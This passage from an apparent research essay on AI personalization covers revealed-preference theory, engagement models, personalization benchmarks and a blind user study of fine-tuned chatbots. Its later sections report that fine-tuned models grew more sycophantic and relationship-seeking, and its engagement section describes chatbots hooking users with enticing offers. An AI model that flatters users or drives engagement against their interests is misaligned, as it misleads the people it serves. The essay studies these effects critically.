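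The test also assumes that the value of the answer stays the same overnight. The day before, she may not know that the problem will be unusually hard or that she'll have slept badly. Suppose she really does value the answer by 1.386, but when she plans ahead, overconfidence about her energy shifts her towards the hint by 2.386. She would then choose the answer 80% of the time in the evening and 27% the day before, the same as under the temptation account, but the evening choice would be the one to trust. She might also pick hints in advance to make the researcher think she's diligent. If she chooses twice as randomly when the problem is a day away, the predictions become 67% and 38%, which take more data to tell apart.

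A result of 27% is therefore evidence of temptation only if we assume that she sees her interests more clearly the day before. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It is reasonable here, and a researcher can make it safer, for example by showing her the actual problem when she chooses.

Economists have a similar result about procrastination. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies a person who decides repeatedly whether to complete a task before a deadline, and who may give extra weight to the present. It shows that if completion never becomes less likely as the deadline approaches, any degree of present bias can fit the data exactly under some distribution of costs and benefits. The result covers people who foresee their own bias fully and people who don't foresee it at all. A student who hands in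 every problem set at the last minute may be a procrastinator, or she may have been waiting for an evening when the work would be less of a burden.

### When more use means less benefit

Companies see how much people use a product, but they rarely see people choose a day ahead. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how treating usage as a sign of value can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare.

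Their model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos who has an impulsive self (system 1) and a deliberate self (system 2). After each item, system 1 is hooked with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", and the user then takes the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

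System 2 wants 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1−p) items on average, which cost W each and give system 2 nothing. So

usage = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p),

benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

Because system 2 also decides whether to visit in the first place, the user stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

In this example, v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. System 2 wants five items and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

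| Moreishness p | Unwanted items | Total usage | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Usage doubles while the benefit falls to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits and usage drops from ten items to zero. In this model, the platform sees steady growth, and then people delete their accounts without warning.

Better content can produce the same growth in usage. With p at 0, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 also takes usage from five items to ten, but the benefit rises from 5 to 10. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which change it has made. For a chatbot, the items could be exchanges in a conversation. Ending every reply with an enticing offer to do something else might raise p, while answering a wider range of questions well might raise q.

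Usage can mislead even without temptation. Suppose p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9, but v drops to 1.4. Usage again goes from five to ten, but the benefit falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This matters for tutoring because a chatbot that gives hints will usually have longer conversations than one that gives answers, whether or not the hints are any good.

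Moreish content can still be good for the user, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, say v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit increases from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where usage is six items. A platform that keeps raising p until usage peaks will reach about 13.6 items and a benefit of zero.

A platform needs other evidence to tell whether it is serving its users. It can ask people how long they wanted to stay, or check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. It can also insert a break and see whether people leave, which would suggest that system 1 was holding them there. Such checks seem worth making for chatbots, given that Kirk and colleagues found low agreement between engagement and people's stated ratings in *PRISM-X*. The results still need interpreting. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, but someone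 who doubts that people have a coherent inner preference would want a reason for favouring system 2.

### Predicting a person's choices

Choices can still be a better guide than instructions, as Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* In their experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices of their own. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the written instructions. Participants had reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus could depend on either agent's choices.

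The agent with the first 13 choices predicted 74% of the new decisions, the agent with the instructions predicted 71%, and an agent with no information about the person predicted 65%. Two well-chosen decisions were enough to match the accuracy of the agent with the instructions.

The weakness seems to lie in the instructions people wrote. When Claude wrote instructions from a participant's choices, an agent using them reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Participants were also poor at picking the more accurate agent to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than chance.

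This is good evidence that people struggle to put their attitudes to risk into words. It is weaker evidence about which agent serves them, because the score measures agreement with choices the same person made in similar problems. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, repeating it raises an agent's score.

One set of lotteries offers a choice between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, then a choice between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. The second choice divides every chance of winning by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. Many people take the certain prize in the first and the 20% chance in the second, a pattern related to the Allais paradox. Among participants who showed no patterns of this kind, the agent given their choices had no significant advantage. Each additional pattern widened its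 lead by about 1.5 points.

Whether an agent should copy these patterns depends on whether they are mistakes, and people disagree about that. In research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, participants disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An agent that reproduces the pattern might be respecting a person's considered preference for certainty, or repeating an error she would correct if she noticed it.

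For the student, the gap between prediction and service could be much larger. An assistant that always gives her the finished answer matches 80% of her evening choices, and one that always gives a hint matches 20%. These scores are the same whether the liking account or the temptation account is true. But if the temptation account is true, the assistant with the higher score gives her the wrong help every time. Ellis and Huang note that when present bias makes people act differently from what they say, their true preferences may be unclear. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* adds that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people face. If the student has never had a good hint, we can't tell from her log whether she would choose one.

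Assistants that have both a chat history and a user's instructions already have to resolve such conflicts. Ellis and Huang gave agents both and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The student might therefore get more hints from one company's model than from another's, even with the same history and note.

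### What choices can show about the assistant

Behaviour may be more informative about the assistant than about its user. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks whether an AI that chooses on someone's behalf is following her preferences or its own. In his model, each party gives every option a positive weight, and chooses an option with probability equal to its share of the total weight on the menu. With probability α, which he calls compliance, the AI uses the person's weights u. Otherwise it uses its own weights v. The probability that it picks x from a menu is therefore

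α · u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv.

If a chooser has a single set of weights, the ratio of how often they pick one option to how often they pick another stays the same, whatever else is on the menu. A mixture of two different sets will violate this rule in at least some cases, and Suleymanov shows how to recover α from those violations.

His example has three unnamed options. Suppose they are a finished answer, a worked example and a hint, and that the student chooses them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time. Her assistant gives each a third of the time. When hints are unavailable, it gives finished answers 7/15 of the time and worked examples 8/15, so the ratio of finished answers to worked examples falls from 1 to 7/8. The size of this shift in the assistant's own choices is (1/3)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 1/45. A matching calculation that combines the assistant's choices with the student's gives 2/45.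 Compliance is the first result divided by the second, or 1/2. Subtracting the student's half of the mixture leaves relative weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three options in order, so the assistant's own ranking puts hints first and finished answers last, the reverse of the student's.

Even if the model is right, an analyst can't tell from the data whether an assistant whose choices exactly match the student's shares her preferences or merely defers to them. The difference matters because a small drop in compliance is harmless if they share preferences but could do harm if they don't. If the analyst sees only the assistant's choices, four or more options are generally enough to recover both sets of weights, but not to tell which set belongs to the person.

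A researcher could also ask the student about her beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this with models, eliciting their beliefs alongside their choices so that an analyst can attribute a bad decision to a factual error or to misaligned preferences. If the student thinks reading a finished answer teaches her as much as working it out, some of her evening choices come from a false belief, and telling her the truth might change them.

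Suleymanov's framework doesn't address whether the student's choices are lapses, because it defines her preferences as whatever generates those choices. In the worked example, the assistant's leaning towards hints therefore counts as misalignment. But if her note on the settings page expresses what she really wants, that leaning is the part of the assistant's behaviour that serves her. Raising compliance to 1 would make the assistant mimic her habits perfectly.

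## Automated benchmarks: imitating a user and inferring what the user wants

An assistant that mimicked the student's habits perfectly would do very well on some common tests of personalization. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a program or an LLM judge can mark against an answer key, without asking the user anything. This makes it easy to test a model on thousands of users, but the meaning of a high score depends on where the answer key came from. Some benchmarks use what a real user wrote or did as the answer key. Others give an invented user a preference and check whether the model can infer it from clues.

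### Matching what the user wrote

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues created *LaMP*, a benchmark that later work on personalization often builds on. Each item has an input, a target output and a profile of the user's earlier inputs and outputs. In one task, for example, the input is the body of an email, the target is the subject line its author gave it, and the profile holds the author's earlier emails. In three similar tasks, the model writes a journalist's headline, writes the title of a researcher's article, or rewords a tweet in its author's style. In the other three, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags a user gave a film, or how many stars a shopper gave with a review.

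The citation and tagging tasks have right and wrong answers, and the star ratings are scored by the size of the error. For text, Salemi and colleagues use ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share. Suppose our student emails her professor to ask for more time on problem set 4, and her subject line is "quick question". A model suggests "Question about the deadline for problem set 4". It has reproduced one of her two words, and one of its own eight words is hers. ROUGE-1 usually combines these fractions as

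2 × (1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 0.2.

A model that wrote "quick question" would score 1, although the professor would learn more from the other subject line.

Profiles raise scores on LaMP, but not always because they are personal. On email subjects, a small model that Salemi and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.379 without a profile and 0.586 with the most relevant of the author's earlier emails. With a random email from anybody's profile, it scored 0.473, so an example subject line from any writer gave nearly half of the improvement. On citations, a random item from anybody's profile helped much less, raising accuracy from 51.8% to 53.9%, while the most relevant item from the researcher's own profile raised it to 68.8%.

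### Recognizing an author

Word overlap is a poor measure of style, because one person's texts on different subjects may share few words. Forensic linguists use a better method, authorship verification, which estimates whether two texts have the same author. LUAR, a model for this task, learned from millions of Reddit posts to turn a text into a long list of numbers. Training pushed the lists for posts by the same author closer together and those for different authors further apart. To compare two new texts, a researcher computes the cosine similarity of their lists, which is higher when the lists, treated as vectors, point in more similar directions.

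*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can imitate ordinary people's writing, using authorship verification and three other measures. GPT-4.1 summarized individual texts by about 400 authors. A model then received each summary with five other samples of the author's writing, and had to write the text in the author's style. Six models each produced over 40,000 texts. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted these texts as the author's work. On human writing, the verifiers were right about 88% to 91% of the time.

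| Type of writing | With five samples | With the summary only |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Models that had never seen a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist more than nine times out of ten (last column), so the high scores for news are not good evidence of mimicry. The likely reason is that journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject. Providing writing samples raised the acceptance rate by only a few points for news and about eleven for email. On blogs, where personal style matters more, the samples roughly doubled the rate, but the verifiers still rejected about four texts in five.

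Giving the models up to ten samples made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text made the results worse, cutting the acceptance rate for emails from 95% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of the author's range. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so today's models may be better mimics.

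Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, measured how far such imitations are from the real author's writing. He had Qwen 3, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, write 1,000 blog posts in the styles of 50 bloggers, using three personalization methods and a generic baseline. He then used LUAR to compare these posts with the bloggers' real ones.

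| Text compared with an author's real posts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Other posts by the same author | 0.756 |
| Posts by a different person | 0.626 |
| Personalized model, best method | 0.508 |
| Generic model | 0.484 |

The best method covered less than a tenth of the distance from the generic model to the author. By this measure, a stranger's posts resembled the author's more than any imitation did.

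*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) reports that LUAR scores distinguish generated texts by the blogger they were meant to imitate, which suggests that LUAR doesn't simply mark down all machine-written text. Two generated texts aimed at the same blogger looked more alike than two aimed at different bloggers about 92% of the time. Generated texts were also slightly closer to the blogger they imitated than to other bloggers (0.497 against 0.459). The personalization therefore had an effect, but it produced variations on the model's own style. LUAR may still score the texts somewhat lower because a machine wrote them, and the study didn't ask readers whether the posts sounded right.

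An LLM judge gave a more favorable result. Sawant had the judge read each blogger's posts, list five traits of the style and check new texts against the list. Posts from a model with a written style profile showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43%. A score that rates imitations above the author's own writing is not a sound measure of likeness. The model scored higher because an LLM had made its profile in much the same way as the judge made its checklist, so the model was following a description similar to the judge's criteria. The checklist was also unstable, since two lists for the same blogger had little in common.

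The wording of the task can also inflate scores. When the prompt included the opening sentence of the real post, the judge attributed half of the *generic* model's texts to the blogger. When the prompt used a neutral summary instead, the figure fell to 22%.

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures themselves. Each measure had to pick which of two texts was closer in style to a sample of someone's writing. The best measure, GPT-4.1 as a judge, was right 81% of the time when one text was by the same author and the other was by someone else writing in the same genre. It was right 68% of the time when a model wrote both texts and only one was personalized, which is the comparison a study of personalization needs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Combining several measures generally worked better than relying on one.

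In a small human evaluation, Jangra and colleagues found an agreement ratio of 0.64 on style but only 0.40 on which text was more useful. Even a perfect measure of style would not tell us whether a text is useful.

### What a perfect imitation would be worth

Suppose these technical problems were solved and a model could reproduce exactly what any user would have written. Given the flour problem and our student's past work, it would repeat her mistake of dividing by the standard deviation and write "t = -0.3". It would get full marks for resemblance, while a tutor that found her mistake would score lower because she would not have written the correction.

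The citation task has the same limitation. If a researcher cited the weaker of two papers because she had never heard of the better one, a model that recommends the better one is marked wrong. Predicting the star rating for a review the shopper has already written gives her no new information.

These scores are more relevant to ghostwriting, where sounding like the user is part of the job, but they don't measure whether an email is accurate or wise to send.

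### Finding a preference in a long chat history

A benchmark can avoid rewarding imitation by testing whether a model's answers suit the user. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built one such benchmark, REALPREF, in *Towards Natural Personalization*. They had GPT-4.1 invent 100 users with 1,300 preferences between them, and write conversations in which the users reveal most of those preferences. Other conversations pad the history to up to 247,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At the end, the user asks something to which one of the preferences is relevant.

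One invented user avoids gym routines because they bore her, and would rather dance at community events. In the most explicit version, she says this directly. In the next, she mentions it during a conversation about her weekends. The third version avoids words such as "like" and "prefer", and she says instead that the thought of a treadmill puts her to sleep. In the most implicit version, the model has to combine several conversations in which she plans to try the gym, loses interest, then joins a flash mob and comes back delighted. Later she asks how to stay active.

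The model answers in its own words, picks from four options, or says whether one particular option would suit her. Claude Sonnet 4 scores the free answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. GPT-5's scores were lower when the preference came up in passing and lower still when it was implicit, and they also fell as the history grew longer. A smaller test with Qwen3-235B reports exact scores for awareness and compares two ways of finding relevant material in the history. One retrieves the past exchanges most similar to the question, and the other uses Mem0, which condenses conversations into stored memories.

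| How the user reveals the preference | Retrieval | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| States it directly | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Implies it by how she talks | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Reveals it through experiences over several chats | 3.70 | 4.29 |

Models also did worse when they had to extend a preference to a new area, for example by inferring a taste for independent films from a taste for unconventional food and make-up.

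The question format strongly affects how well a model can score without knowing anything about the user. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the four-option questions without any user history, and it got 56% right, where guessing would give 25%. If three options are gym routines and the fourth is dancing, the odd one out is easy to spot. On the yes-or-no version, the same model scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 70% on the multiple-choice version would therefore be only 14 points above what this model scored without any history.

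The marking scheme for free answers has a different weakness, which is that an answer essentially has to mention the preference to score above 1 for awareness. A model that simply suggests a salsa night might do well on alignment but badly on awareness, while one that opens with "since you find gyms monotonous" can do well on both. Some users would find the reminder helpful and others irritating.

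Guo and colleagues also deliberately included preferences that are unconventional or mildly bad for the user, such as eating fast food late at night, so that a model couldn't do well by giving everyone sensible advice without learning anything from the user's history. But a preference that common sense can't predict may also have little to do with the user's welfare. For example, a model gets full marks for alignment when it recommends burgers to a user who likes eating them late at night.

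The woman who tried the gym and then dancing is only an apparent exception, because GPT-4.1 chose her preference first and then wrote an experience to explain it. She could not have tried dancing and found that she hated it, as a real person could. An informed-desire theorist would take a real person's preference seriously if she had formed it by experience.

### When the profile doesn't mention the preference

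In REALPREF, the user's history concerns the same sort of thing as the question, but in real profiles it often doesn't. A user who has talked only about work may ask for help after a painful argument with his brother. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply a user's history to a question on a different subject, using 3,504 invented people and 12,239 dialogues.

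In the first task, the dialogues contain signs of where a user falls on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and conscientiousness. The user then describes something upsetting. The model has to infer the user's most prominent trait, identify strategies for managing emotion that suit people with that trait, choose one that fits the event, and write a supportive reply. One strategy is reappraisal, which means finding another way to think about what happened. The answer key draws on psychological research that links traits to strategies.

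In the second task, the model infers a person's occupation from his description of his duties and matches it to one of six types of vocational interest. It then predicts whether his leisure activities belong to the same type. Half of them do, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the model had | First task: strategy matched the key | First task: wording overlap with the reference reply (BLEU) | Second task: correct |
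|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% | 3.1 | 50.0% |
| The full history | 18.4% | 3.0 | 60.8% |
| A summary of the history | 24.2% | 3.4 | 62.2% |
| Training on similar cases | 18.0% | 9.1 | 84.0% |

Each figure is an average over six models, and the six in the bottom row were mostly smaller. Training on similar cases brought the replies much closer to the reference replies on BLEU, which, like ROUGE, measures overlap in wording. But the trained models chose the expected strategy less often than models that knew nothing about the person. Someone who looked only at the wording would have concluded that training had made the models better at personalizing their support.

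Jiang and colleagues then made the task easier in stages. When the history stated the preference outright, two trained models got every item right. When the researchers supplied the intermediate inferences and left only the step from trait to strategy, the same models scored 57% and 68%. So the models could use a stated preference, and much of the difficulty was in inferring from a trait what help someone needs.

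A reply can score low because the model misjudged the person or because it linked traits to strategies differently from the answer key. When GPT-5-mini worked out its own links, they differed markedly from those in the key.

The answer key also reflects people in general. Suppose a strategy works best for 60 out of 100 people with a certain trait. A model that recommends it to all 100 gets full marks, even though another strategy would have worked better for 40 of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the links between traits and strategies as weak starting assumptions for when nothing better is known, and warn against letting them override what a user says directly.

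### Assigning preferences at random

A model can also look personal without using any information about the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. An LLM judge's rating of how personalized the answers were rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10, while its rating of their quality fell from 8.1 to 6.5. When the judge could compare the answers with a description of a user, the pretence still raised the score, but by much less.

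Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), uses random assignment to remove this advantage. It works as follows:

1. The designers choose ten attributes that show in how users write, such as being enthusiastic, verbose or anxious, and ten styles of answer, such as elaborate, casual or gentle.
2. They draw a random mapping, C, which links each attribute to one style and makes it a like or a dislike. In one run, enthusiastic users might like elaborate answers. In the next, they might dislike casual ones.
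3. Each simulated user normally gets one attribute, or its opposite. An LLM rewrites ordinary prompts to sound like that user, which produces a short chat history.
4. The system being tested sees histories from up to 4,000 training users and can find out how much each of them likes a given answer. It never sees the attributes or the mapping.
5. It then answers new users, with only their histories to go on. An LLM judge scores how strongly each answer shows each style, without rating how personal it seems. The mapping converts these scores into a reward.

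The vector a describes a user's attributes, and her preferences for different styles are p = Ca. The reward for an answer is the sum, over all styles, of her preference for each style times the judge's score for that style.

A toy version with two attributes, enthusiastic and verbose, and two styles, elaborate and casual, shows why this works. One attribute goes with each style, and each link can be a like or a dislike, so there are eight possible mappings. For an enthusiastic user, they come down to four equally likely preferences. (A verbose user gets whichever style is left.)

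In a hypothetical example, the judge gives generic answer A 8 for elaborate style and 3 for casual style, and gives generic answer B 4 for elaborate and 5 for casual. A third, personalized system has learned the mapping from other users and can score 9 on a style the user likes and 2 on one she dislikes.

| An enthusiastic user | Reward for A | Reward for B | Better of A and B | Reward for the personalized answer |
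|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes elaborate answers | 8 | 4 | A | 9 |
| dislikes elaborate answers | −8 | −4 | B | −2 |
| likes casual answers | 3 | 5 | B | 9 |
| dislikes casual answers | −3 | −5 | A | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | Each wins half | 3.5 |

Both generic answers average zero, and each beats the other half the time. If a biased judge gives A an extra point for being elaborate, A gains a point in the top row and loses one in the row below. The personalized answer beats both in every row.

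Spohn and colleagues prove this in general. If the average entry of C is zero and C is drawn independently of the users and answers, an answer that doesn't depend on the user's history has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. If Ca is also as likely to take any value as its negative, two such answers each win 50% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. These are averages over many mappings, so a generic model can still score well by chance in a single run.

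Stereotypes don't help either, because a system that assumes enthusiastic people like casual answers will be wrong under as many mappings as it is right. To beat 50% on average, it has to learn from the training users which preference goes with enthusiasm in this run, and recognize enthusiasm in a new user's messages.

The best method in the main comparison trained a small classifier to predict a user's strongest preference from her history, then instructed the model to write to that preference. With Qwen-3.5-27B, it won 1.79 comparisons against the generic model for every one it lost, or about 64% excluding ties. Methods that looked up similar users won about 1.17 for every loss. A system given each user's true preference won only 2.88 for every loss, or 74%, partly because many questions leave little room for style.

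The result depends on how much information the system has. The best method's ratio rose to 2.21 with four past conversations per user instead of two, and to 4.61 with only two attributes and two styles.

The same method also lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it avoids repeating common falsehoods, from 81% to about 70.5%. The APM score doesn't measure this drop, so a model could score well on APM while giving a user less accurate answers in her favourite style.

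Random assignment makes APM the cleanest of these tests of whether a model has learned something about its users, but it also means that the users have no reasons for their preferences. An enthusiastic user likes elaborate answers in one run and dislikes them in the next because the designers drew a different mapping from traits to preferences, and neither kind of answer benefits her.

### What the answer keys leave out

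All of these benchmarks can show that a model lacks something it would need to serve a user. A model that loses track of a directly stated preference in a long history, for example, won't act on our student's note about wanting to solve problems alone. High scores are harder to interpret. In a benchmark like REALPREF, the student could be assigned a preference for either hints or finished answers, and a model would score well by giving her whichever was assigned. Her chances in the exam would not affect the score.

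None of these benchmarks measures whether a person was better off, because each answer key is either text and choices from the past or a preference that somebody assigned. The bloggers whose style Sawant's models imitated wrote their posts between 1999 and 2004 and never saw the imitations. The users in REALPREF, VIBE-Bench and APM are not real people.

A better LLM judge wouldn't fill this gap, even leaving aside how often judges and simulated users differ from the people they stand in for. Guo and colleagues had people score answers using the same guide as Claude, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly (0.88), but those people were judging whether an answer fitted somebody else's assigned preference. These benchmarks also don't test whether knowing a user makes a model more inclined to flatter her, which needs separate tests. Guo and colleagues propose following real users on a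 live platform over time, and Jiang and colleagues also leave outcomes for real users as an open question.

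## Experiments in which people compare personalized and generic answers

Researchers don't need an invented answer key if they show people personalized and generic answers side by side and ask which they prefer. Kirk and colleagues did this in 2025 with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier, so the participants could judge models trained on their own past ratings.

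### Four models, compared blind

The generic model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Kirk and colleagues made two more models by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. The pooled model learned from everybody's PRISM ratings and had no information about who was asking. The personalized model learned from the same ratings and also from who had given each one. The fourth model was Llama without fine-tuning but with a profile of the participant in its prompt. Its size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and the detail of the profile varied at random between participants.

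Each participant had four sets of conversations, one each about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each set, they first typed one message, read four replies, and picked the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalized. Then they chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. The models appeared in random positions under labels such as "Model A", so participants didn't know which was which.

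The pooled model is the most useful part of the design. A personalized model that beats a generic one may have learned what this person likes, or only what people like in general. Comparing it with the pooled model helps show which.

### How the personalized model learns from one person

Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced the training objective, called P-DPO. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, training tries to make this loss small:

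loss = −[α · ln σ(β · m(u)) + (1 − α) · ln σ(β · m(u₀))],

where

m(u) = ln(π(y₁|x,u) / π₀(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x,u) / π₀(y₂|x)).

- x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the person preferred, and y₂ is the answer she rejected.
- π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. Each gives a probability of writing a particular answer.
- u is the person's embedding, the string of numbers that represents her, and u₀ is a generic embedding for someone the model knows nothing about.
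- m(u) is the margin. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one when it has her embedding.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.
- β controls how far the model departs from the original. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to bring the loss down.
- α divides the weight between pleasing this person and pleasing people in general.

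Kirk and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5. Suppose our student preferred a finished answer to a hint. Before training, both margins are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the model with her embedding is four times as likely as the original to write the finished answer and half as likely to write the hint. Her margin is then ln 4 − ln 0.5 = 2.08, and σ(0.5 × 2.08) is 0.74. With the generic embedding, the finished answer is twice as likely as before and the hint is unchanged, so the margin is ln 2 = 0.69 and σ(0.5 × 0.69) is 0.59. Together, these values lower the loss to 0.42.

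The pooled model is trained with ordinary DPO, which is the same calculation without u. The personalized model can learn little about any one person, because it builds each person's embedding by mixing ten components that all participants share. Only the ten mixing weights are specific to that person, and PRISM has an average of about 46 ratings per person for learning them.

### A small gain from personal data

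Participants chose the personalized model's first reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. Four equally popular models would get 25% each. Fine-tuning therefore helped, while putting a profile in the prompt made the model less popular than giving it no information.

Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the pooled ratings. After full conversations, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the generic one and the personalized model 5.8 points higher, so training on pooled ratings alone achieved about three quarters of the gain. In the rankings, the personalized model beat the pooled one 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%). Its lead in first choices was borderline significant (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons).

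This result makes other comparisons with a generic model harder to interpret. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's tastes as a weighted mix of shared reward functions and learns the weights from only ten responses. People preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. Kirk and colleagues' personalized model beat the generic one less often, 59% of the time, but we can't tell from either figure alone how much of the preference came from knowing the user.

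Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap may be small because people largely agree about what makes a good answer. The pooled model may also already be somewhat personal, because people with different tastes ask different questions, and a model can learn which kind of answer suits which kind of question. The small amount of data per person could also explain the gap. None of the four models used another participant's embedding, which would have tested more directly whether the embeddings hold anything specific to a person.

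Some evidence suggests that people disagree more than this. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They then compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, another standard method. Real differences in taste could explain the low correlations, but so could noise, because these users had asked an average of only 59 different questions to compare up to 20 models. Since the two methods give such different results from the same votes, I would not read either figure as a measure of how much people differ.

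Participants were also poor at telling whether a model had information about them. They picked the pooled model's first reply as the most personalized about 1.5 times as often as the generic model's, although neither model had any. They picked the prompted model's reply, which did draw on a profile, less often than the generic model's. In 79% of cases, the reply that felt most personalized was also the one they liked most, so their judgments of personalization may have reflected little more than which reply they liked.

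### Longer and more flattering answers

The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favourite by about 1.6, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their analysis with length held constant. In the table, a figure of 1 means people were as likely to choose the model as the generic one.

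| Compared with the generic model | Personalized | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first reply | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| The same, at equal length | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Ranked first after the conversations | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| The same, at equal length | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating out of 100 | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| The same, at equal length | +3.3 | +2.5 | −2.0 |

Much of the fine-tuned models' advantage disappears at equal length, and so does most of the prompted model's disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues interpret the personalized model's remaining lead as evidence that the embeddings capture more than a preference for long answers. The first replies and the ratings give some support for this, but the support is weak because both fine-tuned models have the same chance of being ranked first at equal length.

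It isn't clear that these comparisons should hold length constant. Doing so corrects an error if people mistook length for quality, but it removes a real benefit if they chose longer replies for the extra detail, and their choices are consistent with both explanations.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The second column shows how much higher the two fine-tuned models scored than the other two. The third shows how many more rating points a conversation received for each additional point on the trait, with the other traits and length held constant.

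| Trait | Effect of fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate roughly how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' lead of about 7 points. By this estimate, sycophancy accounts for about a sixth of the lead, and specificity, which could well be useful, accounts for about twice as much. These are correlations, since nobody varied flattery at random, and the scores were low in absolute terms (the personalized model averaged 3.1 for sycophancy). Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people rate slightly flattering answers higher and training on those ratings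 then produces more flattery.

The traits also reinforced themselves within a conversation. When a participant's message was more sycophantic, the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be too, and a sycophantic reply in turn predicted a slightly more sycophantic message from the participant. Both pooled and personalized training had this side effect, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing a user makes a model flatter them.

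### Where a profile goes wrong

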